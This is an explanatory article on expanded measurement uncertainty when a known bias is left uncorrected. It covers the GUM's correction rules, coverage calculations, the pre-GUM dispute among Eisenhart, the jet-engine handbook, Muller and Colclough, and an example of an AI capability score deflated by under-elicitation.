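# Including a known but uncorrected bias in expanded measurement uncertainty

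## Bias, correction and coverage intervals

Expanded measurement uncertainty is the number after the "±" in a reported result. When a laboratory gives a length as 100.02 ± 0.01 mm, it has chosen the 0.01 so that intervals made this way contain the true length in a stated share of cases, usually about 95%. The standard rules for calculating expanded uncertainty are in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), published as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. According to the minutes of the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), 747 ISO standards refer to the GUM.

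The GUM's rules start from a result that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant recognised systematic error. Sometimes the laboratory leaves a known error uncorrected. For example, it may know that a balance reads 4 grams light but report the reading unchanged. It can then ignore the bias, add it to the expanded uncertainty, combine it with the other uncertainties as a sum of squares, or report an interval that is longer on one side. The resulting intervals differ in width and in how often they contain the true value.

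### Error and bias

The measurand is the quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. "The length of this steel bar" is an adequate definition for a measurement in millimetres, but for micrometre accuracy JCGM says the definition should include the temperature and air pressure, because the bar's length depends on both. Two people who use different definitions can get different results even if both measure correctly.

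The error of a result is the result minus the true value of the measurand, and it has two parts. Random error varies unpredictably from one repetition to the next, and JCGM, in its vocabulary of metrology, takes its long-run average to be zero. Systematic error JCGM defines as the part that stays constant, or changes predictably, as the measurement is repeated. To separate them, imagine repeating the measurement without end under the same conditions and call the mean of all those results μ. If y is one result and Y the true value, then

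y − Y = (y − μ) + (μ − Y).

The first bracket is the random error and the second is the systematic error, or bias, denoted δ. The bias is negative when results run low and positive when they run high. When δ is negative, its absolute value is called the shortfall. *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry, 1997) gives an example in which a measuring machine's readings of a reference standard average 4.0 μm less than the standard's calibrated length, so δ = −4.0 μm and the shortfall is 4.0 μm.

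A correction is the amount one adds to a result to compensate for the bias, so it has the opposite sign:

corrected result = y − δ.

For the machine above, that means adding 4.0 μm to each reading. (Usage varies a little. In its vocabulary JCGM keeps the word "bias" for the *estimate* of a systematic error, while the GUM mentions that people often use it for the error itself, which is the sense of δ here. The difference starts to matter once the estimate has an uncertainty of its own.)

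Taking more readings helps with only one of the two parts. Suppose single readings scatter around their mean with standard deviation s. The mean of n independent readings then has a variance of s²/n, and so a standard deviation of s/√n: four readings halve the scatter, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. But each reading is the true value plus δ plus its own random error, and therefore

mean of n readings = Y + δ + (mean of the n random errors).

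Only the last term shrinks as n grows. Every reading contains the same δ, so the average does too. If a laboratory's machine reads low, taking more readings makes the average more precise but does not remove the bias.

### From standard to expanded uncertainty

Uncertainty and error are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. The error of a result is a single difference, which nobody can know exactly. Its uncertainty describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the result. (This definition is likely to last: in January 2026 the committee sent a new edition of its vocabulary to a vote with the definition of uncertainty unchanged.)

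The standard uncertainty, u, is the uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. A Type A evaluation obtains it by statistical analysis of repeated observations, such as the s/√n above. A Type B evaluation uses anything else, such as earlier data, a calibration certificate or general knowledge of the instrument. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a factory floor whose temperature lies somewhere between 20 and 30 °C. If every temperature in that range is equally likely, the standard deviation is the width of the range divided by √12, which is 2.9 °C, and no repeated readings are needed. The labels Type A and Type B refer only to the method of evaluation, not to whether the error is random or systematic. For example, a Type A evaluation can give the uncertainty of a correction for a systematic effect.

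A result usually has several sources of uncertainty. When they are independent and each feeds straight into the result, the combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares:

u_c = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …).

The general formula weights each source of uncertainty by how strongly the result depends on it, and adds terms for sources that vary together. The measuring machine has three uncertainty components. The reference standard has a standard uncertainty of 1.5 μm. The bias estimate rests on 15 readings with a standard deviation of 3.0 μm, which contributes 3.0/√15, or about 0.8 μm. All other sources together contribute 5.0 μm. The square root of the sum of the three squares is 5.3 μm, only slightly more than the largest component. Large terms dominate the sum because they are squared, which also matters if a bias is included under the same square root.

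That sum does not include the 4.0 μm bias. A corrected bias contributes to u_c only through the uncertainty of the correction, which can be small even when the correction is large. *Combined Standard Uncertainty*, a chapter of the guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that the uncertainty of a correction should not be confused with the systematic error, because it measures incomplete knowledge of the correction needed.

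The expanded uncertainty U is the combined standard uncertainty multiplied by a coverage factor k:

U = k × u_c.

The usual report is then y ± U. The factor is typically between 2 and 3, and at NIST it is 2 by convention.

### Coverage

The coverage is the share of intervals that would contain the true value if the whole measurement were repeated many times, with the true value and the bias held fixed and an interval drawn around each result. *Classical and Bayesian statistical methods for low-level metrology* (2024) illustrates this with a hundred replications of one measurement, about five of which give an interval that misses the true value. The nominal coverage is the share that the measurement report states or implies, such as 95%. Some metrologists instead read this percentage as a degree of belief about the one interval in hand, a view that *On the meaning of coverage probabilities*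 (2009) defends. The interval need not be symmetric, and JCGM notes that it need not be centred on the measured value.

The link between k = 2 and 95% comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that errors tend to follow when they are the sum of many small independent effects. The interval from y − U to y + U contains the true value exactly when y lies within U of the true value. So one can forget about the moving intervals and ask how often the result lands close enough. With no bias, results centre on the true value with standard deviation u, and "close enough" means within k standard deviations. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a normal variable falls below its mean plus z standard deviations. Then for k = 2

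coverage = Φ(2) − Φ(−2) = 0.9772 − 0.0228 ≈ 0.954.

NIST's *Expanded Uncertainty* gives the coverage probabilities for other values of k: 68.27% for k = 1, 90% for k = 1.645, 99% for k = 2.576 and 99.73% for k = 3. Exactly 95% coverage requires k = 1.96, which practitioners round up to 2.

These percentages assume that u is well known. When u is estimated from only a few readings, k must be larger to give the same coverage. In one JCGM example, the u_c of a 100-gram weight has nine degrees of freedom (roughly the information from ten readings), and 95% coverage requires k = 2.26. The percentages also assume that the results centre on the true value, which they do not when a bias is left uncorrected.

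### A score of 62 that should be 66

In this example, an AI model scores 62 out of 100 on a capability test. The combined standard uncertainty from all sources except the bias is u = 2.5, so the expanded uncertainty with k = 2 is U = 5. Earlier work has established that tests run this way give scores 4 points too low, so the bias is δ = −4. In practice δ would have its own uncertainty, but we treat it as exact for now.

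The shortfall is due to under-elicitation, meaning that the testers drew out less than the model can do. They may not have prompted it carefully or given it outside tools, both of which the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists among the ways to improve a trained model's performance. Tasks that the model could have solved then count as failures, so the score is a lower bound that a better-equipped tester may exceed, as *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues.

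The measurand here is the score the model would get if the test drew out everything it can do. This choice creates the bias, because 62 would need no correction if the measurand were only the model's performance with these prompts and tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026) makes the related argument that a published capability claim without a description of the elicitation is about a test configuration rather than the model.

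Suppose first that the testers correct the score. They add 4 and report 66 ± 5, an interval from 61 to 71. Adding a constant shifts every result equally, so the standard deviation is still 2.5. The corrected results centre on the true value, and the coverage is the full 95.4%.

Now suppose that they ignore the bias and report 62 ± 5, an interval from 57 to 67. This looks harmless, since 66 is inside it. But coverage concerns the whole run of results that the test would produce, and 62 is only their average. If the true value is 66, an interval of ± 5 contains it whenever the score falls between 61 and 71. The lower limit is just 0.4 standard deviations below the average score of 62, and the upper limit is 3.6 above it:

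coverage = Φ(3.6) − Φ(−0.4) = 0.9998 − 0.3446 ≈ 0.655.

So the nominal 95% interval contains the true value about 65.5% of the time. Out of 1,000 repetitions, about 345 would give an interval entirely below the true value, and most likely none would give one entirely above it. When the interval misses, anyone who trusts it will think the model is weaker than it is.

The same calculation works for a bias of any size. What matters is the ratio of the bias to the standard uncertainty:

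coverage = Φ(k − |δ|/u) + Φ(k + |δ|/u) − 1.

With k = 2 and u = 2.5 it gives these values:

| Shortfall (points) | Shortfall ÷ u | Coverage of y ± 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 95.0% |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 92.7% |
| 2.5 | 1 | 84.0% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 65.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 7.5 | 3 | 15.9% |

The top rows support the GUM's allowance for laboratories to ignore a correction that is insignificant compared with the combined standard uncertainty. The loss of half a percentage point of coverage there is negligible. Coverage then falls faster as the bias grows, and once the bias is as large as U, the interval contains the true value no more than about half the time.

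Averaging more runs makes the coverage worse. Suppose the standard uncertainty of 2.5 comes entirely from scatter between runs, and the testers average four runs instead of one. The standard uncertainty u halves to 1.25 and U halves to 2.5, but the shortfall is still 4, which is now 3.2 times u, so the coverage drops to 11.5%. With sixteen runs, the interval would be narrower still and would contain the true value about five times in a million.

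Correcting the score would solve all of this, at least as long as the 4 points are exact. Testers who leave the 62 uncorrected have to account for the shortfall in the interval instead. Which of the several methods in use for this achieve their stated coverage?

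## How random and systematic errors were combined before the GUM

Most of these methods are older than the GUM. They came out of a dispute, from the 1960s to the 1980s, over systematic errors whose exact size was unknown. Everyone agreed that independent random errors combine in quadrature, as the square root of the sum of their squares. They disagreed about whether to include a systematic error under the same square root, add it afterwards, or keep it out of the total.

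### Eisenhart's two numbers

Churchill Eisenhart, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), opposed including systematic error in a combined total. Eisenhart (1963), in *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems*, argued that a laboratory should separately state the standard deviation of its measurement process and credible bounds on its systematic error. Setting those bounds takes judgement, because absurdly wide bounds are safe but useless, and the experimenter becomes less comfortable with them as they narrow. A total that includes such bounds has no definite confidence level, so Eisenhart would allow a figure like "95%" only where the systematic error was negligible.

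Eisenhart also had a practical reason for stating bias and standard deviation separately. A process with a standard deviation of 1 and no bias has the same root-mean-square error as one with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a bias of 0.97, so a single combined figure does not distinguish them. If the errors are normally distributed, the unbiased process is off by more than 2 units in 4.6% of measurements, and the biased one in about 2 in 100,000. But the error is below half a unit in 38% of measurements from the unbiased process and only 3% from the biased one. Eisenhart thought the biased process more accurate for most purposes, but the choice depends on which errors matter to the user, who needs both the bias and the standard deviation to decide.

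Eisenhart used the example of a chequebook to show how much the bounds themselves depend on assumptions. A man has 20 cheques outstanding. To save time, he adds up only the dollars, which come to $312, and allows 50 cents per cheque for the missing cents, for an estimate of $322. The question is how far this estimate can be from the true total.

| Assumption about the error on each cheque | Limits on the total error |
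|---|---|
| 50 cents, always in the same direction | ±$10.00 |
| 50 cents, either direction equally likely | ±$4.00 |
| Anything up to 50 cents, all values equally likely | ±$2.53 |
| Normal, with 50 cents as two standard deviations | ±$2.19 |
| Triangular, with small errors likelier than large ones | ±$1.79 |
| Normal, with 50 cents as three standard deviations | ±$1.46 |

The first limit is certain and the others are for 95% probability. (Eisenhart printed ±$7.00 in the second row. That is 14 cheques at 50 cents each, and he seems to have forgotten to subtract the 6 that err the other way.)

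Strictly speaking, he added, the probability calculations do not apply, because each rounding error is a fixed number, and so is their sum. The ±$2.53 limits describe the method's long-run performance: a man who always estimated this way would be right 95% of the time if his rounding errors were uniformly distributed. They probably aren't, because many prices fall just below a whole dollar, such as $2.98. Much of the later dispute is about the question this example raises, which is whether to consider this month's fixed error or the different errors made over a lifetime.

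Eisenhart's 1968 article in *Science*, which the National Bureau of Standards reprinted in 1983, is a little more permissive. It allows an overall figure if the two separate ones are given with it and the total is at least the systematic bound plus three standard errors. For a standard error of 1.5 km/s and a systematic bound of 0.7 km/s, the minimum total is 0.7 + 3 × 1.5 = 5.2 km/s. If the standard error has only nine degrees of freedom, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.3 and the total to about 7 km/s. Eisenhart disliked "a ± b" without further explanation because some readers would take b as the outer limit of error, while others would take it as a standard error and allow at least 3b. In a companion article, his colleague Harry Ku argued for reporting both numbers because a customer can always combine them but can't recover them from the total alone.

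### The engineers' sum

People who test jet engines wanted one number. Manufacturers and test facilities were each calculating uncertainty in their own way, so nobody could compare their results. Abernethy, Powell and colleagues (1973), in *Uncertainty in Gas Turbine Measurements*, a handbook for the US Air Force, offered a single method with no alternatives, taken over from the rocket industry. They admitted that no such number could be rigorous, since it mixes a statistic with a judgement, but thought the need great enough to justify an arbitrary standard:

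U = ±(B + t95·S).

S is the standard deviation of the random error. The multiplier t95 comes from Student's t distribution. It is 2 when S rests on 30 or more degrees of freedom and larger when it rests on fewer. B is the bias limit, an upper limit on the systematic error that engineers set from special tests, comparisons between facilities or, failing those, expert judgement. What goes into B depends on the kind of bias:

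| Bias | What the engineer does |
|---|---|
| Large and known | Removes it by calibration |
| Small and known | Corrects it, or leaves it in and counts it in B |
| Large and unknown | Assumes that good control of the test has eliminated it |
| Small, with unknown sign and size | Counts it in B as equal limits on both sides |
| Small, with known sign but unknown size | Counts it in B as unequal limits |

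An engineer could leave a small known bias in the result if correcting it was too much trouble, and widen the interval to account for it.

Abernethy and colleagues wrote that the National Bureau of Standards recommended adding the two parts, and cited Eisenhart and Ku. This is a generous reading. Eisenhart accepted a sum only next to its parts, and with three standard errors in it rather than two. (The handbook does ask for the parts to be available, if only in an appendix.)

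Abernethy and colleagues put the coverage of the interval ±(B + 2S) above 95% under any reasonable assumption about how biases are distributed, but thought this impossible to prove because nobody can know that distribution. It can be proved without knowing the distribution if the bias lies between −B and +B and the random errors are normal with a well-known S. Coverage is lowest when the bias is at one limit, say +B. The interval then excludes the true value only if the random error exceeds 2S in the same direction, which has a probability of 2.3%, or 2B + 2S in the other direction, which has a probability of at most 2.3%. Coverage is therefore at least 95.4% for any distribution of the bias within those limits.

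The handbook's rule for combining biases can understate the uncertainty. A real measurement has ten or twenty sources of bias, and the handbook sets B to the square root of the sum of their squared limits, on the grounds that some biases will be positive and some negative. For two biases with limits of 3 and 4, this gives B = 5, although together they can reach 7. If S = 1, then U = 5 + 2 × 1 = 7, and when both biases are at their upper limits, the interval contains the true value only half the time. The handbook does add the limits directly when biases share a cause. Its example is an aircraft with four similar engines, each with a bias limit of 36 lb of thrust and an S of 75 lb. The bias limits add to 144 lb, the random parts combine in quadrature to 150 lb, and the reported uncertainty is ±(144 + 2 × 150) = ±444 lb.

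They also warned against combining total uncertainties in quadrature. Suppose one error source has B = 1 and S = 6, and another has B = 11 and S = 1. Each has an uncertainty of ±13, and the two combine in quadrature to ±18.4. Combining the biases and the random parts separately in quadrature, and adding them only at the end, gives ±23.2.

The unequal limits are for one-sided effects. A thermocouple loses heat by radiation and conduction, so this effect can only make it read low, though nobody may know by how much. The interval then has a separate lower and upper end:

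U⁻ = B⁻ − t95·S and U⁺ = B⁺ + t95·S.

The limits run from the reading to the true value, so an instrument that reads low has positive ones (the opposite of the sign of δ). The handbook has four examples, all with t95·S = 2:

| Limits on the bias | Where the true value lies, relative to the reading |
|---|---|
| 0 to +10 degrees | −2 to +12 degrees |
| −5 to +15 lb | −7 to +17 lb |
| +3 to +7 psi | +1 to +9 psi |
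| −8 to −3 degrees | −10 to −1 degrees |

If a thermocouple with limits of 0 and +10 degrees reads 500 degrees, the true temperature is between 498 and 512 degrees. The pressure gauge's interval is odder because it does not include the reading. An engineer who knows that a gauge reads at least 3 psi low could get the same interval by adding 5 psi, the middle of the range, to the reading and reporting ±4 psi.

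When the limits are unequal, signs have to be tracked carefully, and a later example in the handbook contains a sign error. Abernethy and colleagues calculate a compressor's efficiency from its temperatures and pressures. The exit thermocouple may read up to 1 °F low. A higher true exit temperature means a lower true efficiency, so the interval should extend further below the measured efficiency of 85% than above it. But they combine the contributions by squaring them, which loses the minus sign, and their interval of 84.27% to 85.83% extends further above. With the sign kept, the interval is about 84.17% to 85.73%.

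The approach spread widely. Abernethy, Benedict and Dowdell presented it as the basis of two standards of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), and listed US Air Force, NATO and ISO documents that used it. In the NATO countries' joint programme of engine tests, Abdelwahab, Biesiadny and Silver (1987), in *Measurement Uncertainty for the Uniform Engine Testing Program*, found bias errors two to three times as large as the random ones. With biases that large, it makes a real difference whether one adds the two parts or takes their root-sum-square:

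U_ADD = B + 2S

U_RSS = √(B² + (2S)²).

For B = 2.5S, adding B and 2S gives 4.5S, and combining them by root-sum-square gives 3.2S. Engineers customarily labelled these 99% and 95% intervals. The labels make sense if one treats the bias as a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation B/2. The root-sum-square interval then has a coverage of 95.4% whatever the ratio of B to S, and the interval from adding has a coverage of 99.5% in this example. But these coverages are averages over many possible biases. If the bias is fixed at its limit, the root-sum-square interval contains the true value in only 76% of repetitions.

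The 1998 edition of the ASME standard, *Test Uncertainty Instruments and Apparatus*, still divides errors into random and systematic. In the 2005 edition, *Measurement Uncertainty*, engineers may classify errors that way or by the method of evaluation, as Type A and Type B.

By 1980 there were several more formulas about. In a postscript to the reprinted articles, Eisenhart and Ronald Collé went through those in common use and found none clearly superior. Here is what each makes of a result with a standard error s of 2 and two systematic bounds of 3 and 4:

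| Method | Calculation | Overall uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Add everything | 2 × 2 + 3 + 4 | ±11 |
| Bounds in quadrature, then add s | 2 + √(3² + 4²) | ±7 |
| Everything in quadrature | √(2² + 3² + 4²) | ±5.4 |
| Treat each bound as a uniform distribution, then double | 2 × √(2² + (3² + 4²)/3) | ±7.0 |

The same measurement could thus come with ±5.4 or ±11, depending on where the laboratory's staff had learned their statistics.

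### Treating every error as a variance

Muller (1978), in *Some second thoughts on error statements*, proposed describing every error, random or systematic, by a standard deviation and combining all the standard deviations in quadrature. Muller worked at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which was then asking national laboratories for their views on the matter. He had finished the report in 1977 but held it back until the replies were due, to avoid influencing them.

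Muller's main argument was that the variances of independent quantities add whatever the shape of their distributions, but confidence limits generally can't be combined in quadrature. For example, if two independent errors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and +a, the 95% limit for each is 0.95a. Combining these limits in quadrature gives 1.34a, which is 13% below the true 95% limit for the sum, 1.55a. At the 50% level, the same method gives a limit that is 21% too high. It works at every level only for normal distributions. Muller concluded that people should carry standard deviations through the whole calculation and, if they want a safer figure, multiply by 2 or 3 only at the end.

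Muller then argued that random and systematic errors do not differ in kind, because the same error can be random in one context and systematic in another. A laboratory's calibration errors vary across the thousands of weights it calibrates, but a customer who buys one weight has the same calibration error every time it is used. He also rejected the view that random uncertainties are reliable and systematic ones are only guesses. An experienced physicist's estimate of a systematic uncertainty may be no less reliable than a standard deviation calculated from n normally distributed readings, which has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√(2(n − 1)). This is 24% for ten readings and 50% for three.

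Muller's strongest criticism is of "maximum limits", the usual way to describe a systematic error. Such a limit depends on the extreme tail of a distribution, the part people know least about, and has no probability attached to it. The limits must be added linearly for their total to remain a maximum, so the totals soon become unrealistically large. Wide limits can also hide undiscovered errors, because two laboratories whose results disagree due to an unknown effect will not notice if both have padded their intervals.

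This part of the case is strong, but applying it requires a standard deviation for the systematic error. One way to get it was to take the error's maximum limits and assume that every value between them is equally likely. Muller also rejected this. Someone who knows nothing about x also knows nothing about x², but x and x² cannot both be uniformly distributed. The assumption can also understate the standard deviation. A temperature that swings regularly between 20 and 30 °C spends most of its time near the extremes, so its standard deviation is 3.5 °C, not the 2.9 °C of a uniform distribution. Muller wanted the experimenter to estimate the standard deviation directly, for example by asking what range would contain the true value about 70% of the time, though he granted that this is not always easy.

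A BIPM working group met in October 1980 and came down largely on Muller's side. Colclough (1987), in *Two Theories of Experimental Error*, reprints its five recommendations, which in short are:

1. Sort the components of uncertainty by how one evaluates them, into categories A and B (the GUM's later Type A and Type B). The two categories do not simply match "random" and "systematic", and people should avoid the term "systematic uncertainty".
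2. Give the category A components as variances or standard deviations, with their degrees of freedom.
3. Give the category B components as approximations to variances, "the existence of which is assumed", and treat them in the same way.
4. Combine everything by the usual rule for variances and express the result as a standard deviation.
5. If an application needs a larger figure, multiply at the end and always state the factor.

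The third recommendation carries most of the weight. With it, a systematic error that nobody has ever seen vary gets a variance by assumption.

### Colclough's objection

Colclough, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, considered that assumption unfounded. He called the BIPM's approach the "randomatic" theory because it treats all errors as random, and he set out to see whether anything justified it.

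He began by classifying errors by what they would do if one repeated the experiment many times. There are four possibilities:

- The error is constant.
- It varies randomly around an average other than zero.
- It varies randomly around zero.
- It varies in some way that is not random, such as a steady drift.

A random error with a non-zero average is a constant error plus a random error around zero. Drift requires better control of the experiment or, failing that, limits on its size. The dispute is therefore about the constant error.

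Colclough did not fully defend traditional practice, because he thought traditionalists often called an error systematic when it was partly random. If someone estimates a die's average from 100 throws and a stranger makes one of them, nobody would treat the stranger's throw as a systematic error. By the same logic, the scatter in another laboratory's result remains random when someone else uses that result, and so does the error of an instrument drawn at random from a known batch. Combining these errors in quadrature is legitimate and makes many traditional uncertainties smaller.

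But he found no good reason to treat the constant part that way. He considered three. The first is the mathematical argument. When two errors a and b add, the square of their sum is

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

If the errors a and b vary independently around zero from one experiment to the next, the 2ab term in (a + b)² averages to zero, and the errors combine in quadrature. If they are the same every time, the term remains and the total error is a + b. The argument for quadrature therefore depends on assuming that systematic errors behave like random ones.

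A barometer's zero error is fixed for its owner. But this systematic error could also be regarded as one member of a real population, the zero errors of all barometers ever built to that design. Colclough accepted that such a population exists but denied that its average has to be zero. A design flaw would shift every barometer's readings in the same direction, and some errors can have only one sign.

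The remaining justification is to treat the probabilities as degrees of belief. An experimenter who knows only that an error is no larger than *a* might consider all values from −*a* to +*a* equally likely, which centres the distribution on zero. Colclough objected that different people will choose different distributions and get different uncertainties. This matters little in ordinary Bayesian statistics, because data soon outweigh the starting belief. But nobody collects data on a systematic error of this kind, since anyone who did would correct for it.

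Combining systematic errors in quadrature can understate the uncertainty. Suppose that two systematic errors each have limits of ±a. Adding the limits gives ±2a, whereas treating the errors as normally distributed and combining them in quadrature gives ±1.41a at the same confidence level. If both errors lie near the same limit, the total error is close to 2a in magnitude, and the narrower interval will exclude the true value in almost every repetition of the experiment.

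Colclough's own rules add the limits of the constant parts and combine the random parts in quadrature. For 95% confidence, they set each end of the interval so that only 2.5% of results would miss on that side if the constant part were at the corresponding extreme. With normal errors, the interval's half-width is the sum of the limits plus 1.96 standard deviations. This is nearly the engineers' formula, except that it adds the separate bias limits instead of combining them in quadrature. In the earlier example with bias limits of 3 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1, Colclough's interval is about ±9 rather than ±7, and its coverage stays above 95% even when both biases are at their limits.

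### What each side has to assume

The two sides meant different things by repeating a measurement. For Colclough, uncertainty is the largest conceivable error of one particular experiment, and repeating that experiment repeats its systematic errors. Coverage calculated with the bias held fixed, as for the AI model's score, follows the same idea. Muller's variances describe either what happens over many experiments with different systematic errors or what a reasonable person should believe about a single experiment. If the man with the chequebook uses ±$2.53 every month for years, and his rounding errors are uniform, the true total will be within that range of his own total 95% of the time. If he instead adds up the same 20 cheques a hundred times, the rounding errors will be the same each time, so the true total will be within the range either every time or never.

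Colclough's method requires limits that are certain to contain the error, and Eisenhart had already explained why nobody can set those exactly. The limits also become too wide as the number of sources grows. With 20 cheques, the certain limit is four times as wide as the probabilistic one, to guard against a coincidence that will almost never happen. Muller's method requires errors that are centred on zero, and someone must estimate how they vary together if they are not independent. This is reasonable for a long list of small, unrelated effects, and Colclough's worry that they will all have the same sign seems excessive there, though it is justified for one or two large effects. Eisenhart and Collé agreed, and advised keeping a systematic component separate and adding it linearly when it is much larger than the rest.

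The GUM adopted the BIPM recommendations, including the two categories, the assumed variances and the final multiplication. It also kept the requirement that the laboratory first correct the result for every significant known effect, which makes it plausible that the remaining errors are centred on zero. Muller had stated the same condition in his derivation, where a systematic shift is zero, give or take its standard deviation, only if the experimenter has already applied all known corrections.

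A known bias left in the result fails that condition. After correction, the AI model's score of 66 may still be too high or too low, but the testers know that the test behind the uncorrected 62 gives results that average 4 points too low. A standard deviation measures spread around an average, and doesn't measure how far the average itself is off. Colclough made this point against the new method, but it follows equally from Muller's premises. Neither Colclough nor Muller gives a reason to put a known, uncorrected bias under the square root.

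## Why the GUM requires correction, and why laboratories sometimes leave a bias in

The GUM requires laboratories to correct for every significant known effect (clauses 3.2.3 and 3.2.4). It assumes that any error remaining from an effect after correction has an expected value of zero, and that the laboratory has made every effort to find such effects.

In clause 3.2.3, an effect is "significant" if it is large relative to the accuracy the user needs, while clause 3.4.4 lets a laboratory ignore a correction that is small relative to the combined standard uncertainty. A baker who needs flour to the nearest 50 g can use a scale that reads 4 g low. But if the scale's standard uncertainty is 1 g and someone reports its readings with the usual ±2 g, the interval contains the true weight only 2.3% of the time. So anyone who states an uncertainty has to compare the bias with it, even if the user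 doesn't need much accuracy.

### What goes wrong without a correction

The derivation of the rule for combining uncertainties, in Annex E of the GUM, depends on the same cross term, 2ab, as Colclough's objection. If two errors average m₁ and m₂ rather than zero, the cross term averages 2m₁m₂ even though the errors are independent. The GUM avoids this by correcting for the biases first, so that the averages are zero.

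Adding an uncorrected bias to the expanded uncertainty causes problems when somebody uses the result in another calculation. Suppose a balance reads 4 g light and its readings scatter with a standard deviation of 2.5 g. The laboratory doesn't correct the readings, and reports each weighing with an uncertainty of ±9 g, which is the expanded uncertainty of 5 g plus the bias. A customer adds up ten weighings, takes half of 9 g as the standard uncertainty of each, and calculates an expanded uncertainty of 2 × 4.5 × √10, or about 28 g. But the total is on average 40 g too low, so the interval contains the true total only about 7% of the time.

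A second customer subtracts one weighing from another. The bias cancels, so the correct expanded uncertainty is 7.1 g, but the customer calculates 12.7 g from the reported ±9 g. The enlarged uncertainty is therefore far too small for a sum and far too large for a difference. If the laboratory had added 4 g to each reading and reported ±5 g, both customers would have got the right answer.

JCGM makes the same argument more generally against what it calls "safe" uncertainties, which laboratories used to make deliberately large. People who build on someone else's result need the best available value of its uncertainty, because they can't know whether an overestimate or an underestimate would be safe. An uncertainty that is too small creates misplaced trust, while one that is too large can lead a factory to scrap good products or buy more expensive instruments than it needs.

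In the note to clause 6.3.1, JCGM writes that laboratories occasionally leave a known bias uncorrected and enlarge the uncertainty instead. It says "this should be avoided" except in very special circumstances, and adds that evaluating an uncertainty is different from setting a safety limit.

### The correction and its uncertainty

The GUM's example of a correction that has its own uncertainty is a voltmeter connected across a resistor. The meter draws a little current, which lowers the voltage being measured. The GUM gives no numbers, so suppose that a constant current feeds the resistor and that the meter's impedance is 100 times the resistor's. The meter then reads about 1% low, and a reading of 5.000 V needs a correction of 50 mV.

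The size of the correction depends on the ratio of the two impedances. If the laboratory knows this ratio with a standard uncertainty of 2%, the correction has a standard uncertainty of 1 mV (2% of 50 mV). If the scatter in an average of ten readings contributes another 1 mV, the corrected result is 5.050 V with a combined standard uncertainty of 1.4 mV, which includes the uncertainty of the correction but not the 50 mV itself.

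In Annex E, JCGM takes the degree-of-belief view that Colclough objected to, which covers an offset that may exist but that nobody can measure. The laboratory describes its belief about the offset by a distribution and includes the standard deviation under the square root with the other uncertainty components. This works only if the result has already been corrected for the distribution's centre. A person who believes that a meter reads about 50 mV low can't honestly describe that belief by a distribution centred on zero.

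### One correction for a whole calibration curve

JCGM does discuss one case in which correcting may be impractical (clause F.2.4.5). A temperature sensor, for example, needs a different correction at each temperature *t*, and its uncertainty varies too. Its users want a single figure for the whole range. Some laboratories therefore leave the readings alone and report

Y(t) = y(t) ± (U_max + b_max),

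where U_max is the largest expanded uncertainty in the range and b_max the largest correction. (The GUM's b is a correction, so it has the opposite sign to the bias δ.)

JCGM's alternative is to add the same average correction to every reading:

b̄ = 1/(t₂ − t₁) × ∫ b(t) dt, from t₁ to t₂ (F.7a).

This leaves each reading over-corrected or under-corrected by the difference between b(t) and b̄. The variance of those differences over the range is

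u²(b̄) = 1/(t₂ − t₁) × ∫ [b(t) − b̄]² dt (F.7b).

Equations F.7c and F.7d average two other variances over the range in the same way. The first comes from the calibration that determined b(t), and the second from all remaining sources of uncertainty in the reading. The combined variance is the sum of the three (F.7e).

For example, a thermometer used between 0 and 100 °C might need a correction that rises linearly from 0.10 °C at 0 °C to 0.50 °C at 100 °C. The calibration has a standard uncertainty of 0.03 °C, and all other sources contribute 0.05 °C, so the combined standard uncertainty is 0.058 °C. A user who corrected every reading individually could report ±0.12 °C. A user who instead left the readings uncorrected and added the largest correction to the expanded uncertainty would report ±0.62 °C.

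With JCGM's method, the average correction is 0.30 °C. The needed corrections spread evenly over a range of 0.40 °C, which has a standard deviation of 0.40/√12 = 0.115 °C. Hence

u_c = √(0.05² + 0.03² + 0.115²) = 0.129 °C,

and the user adds 0.30 °C to every reading and reports ±0.26 °C. The interval is less than half as wide as ±0.62 °C. Its coverage depends on the temperature, though (the figures count calibration error as varying from one repetition to the next):

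| Temperature | Correction needed | Error left after adding 0.30 °C | Coverage of ±0.26 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0.10 °C | +0.20 °C | 84% |
| 25 °C | 0.20 °C | +0.10 °C | 99.7% |
| 50 °C | 0.30 °C | 0 | over 99.9% |
| 75 °C | 0.40 °C | −0.10 °C | 99.7% |
| 100 °C | 0.50 °C | −0.20 °C | 84% |

Coverage averages about 98% over the range, which is good for someone who measures various temperatures, but it is 84% for someone who measures only boiling water. The JCGM recognises this problem and asks for a clear statement of what U represents when one correction is used for the whole range.

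The lowest coverage that a straight-line correction curve can give is about 84%. If the needed corrections span a range r and the other uncertainties combine to u, the interval extends beyond the error left at either end by 2√(u² + r²/12) − r/2. The minimum of this margin is u, at r = 6u, where the coverage is about Φ(1), or 84%.

JCGM's method can do much worse with other curves. For example, a thermometer might be correct over 95% of its range but read 0.50 °C low in the last 5%. The average correction is then only 0.025 °C and U is 0.25 °C, so the interval almost never contains the true temperature in that last 5%. The crude ±0.62 °C is better here because its coverage stays above 95% everywhere. JCGM's method suits smooth curves and people who use the whole range.

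### Revisions up to 2026

The clauses on correction have not changed since 1995. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) is a new introduction to what is now a suite of documents, which still includes the 2008 text. ISO's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2026), published in July, is a volume of worked examples.

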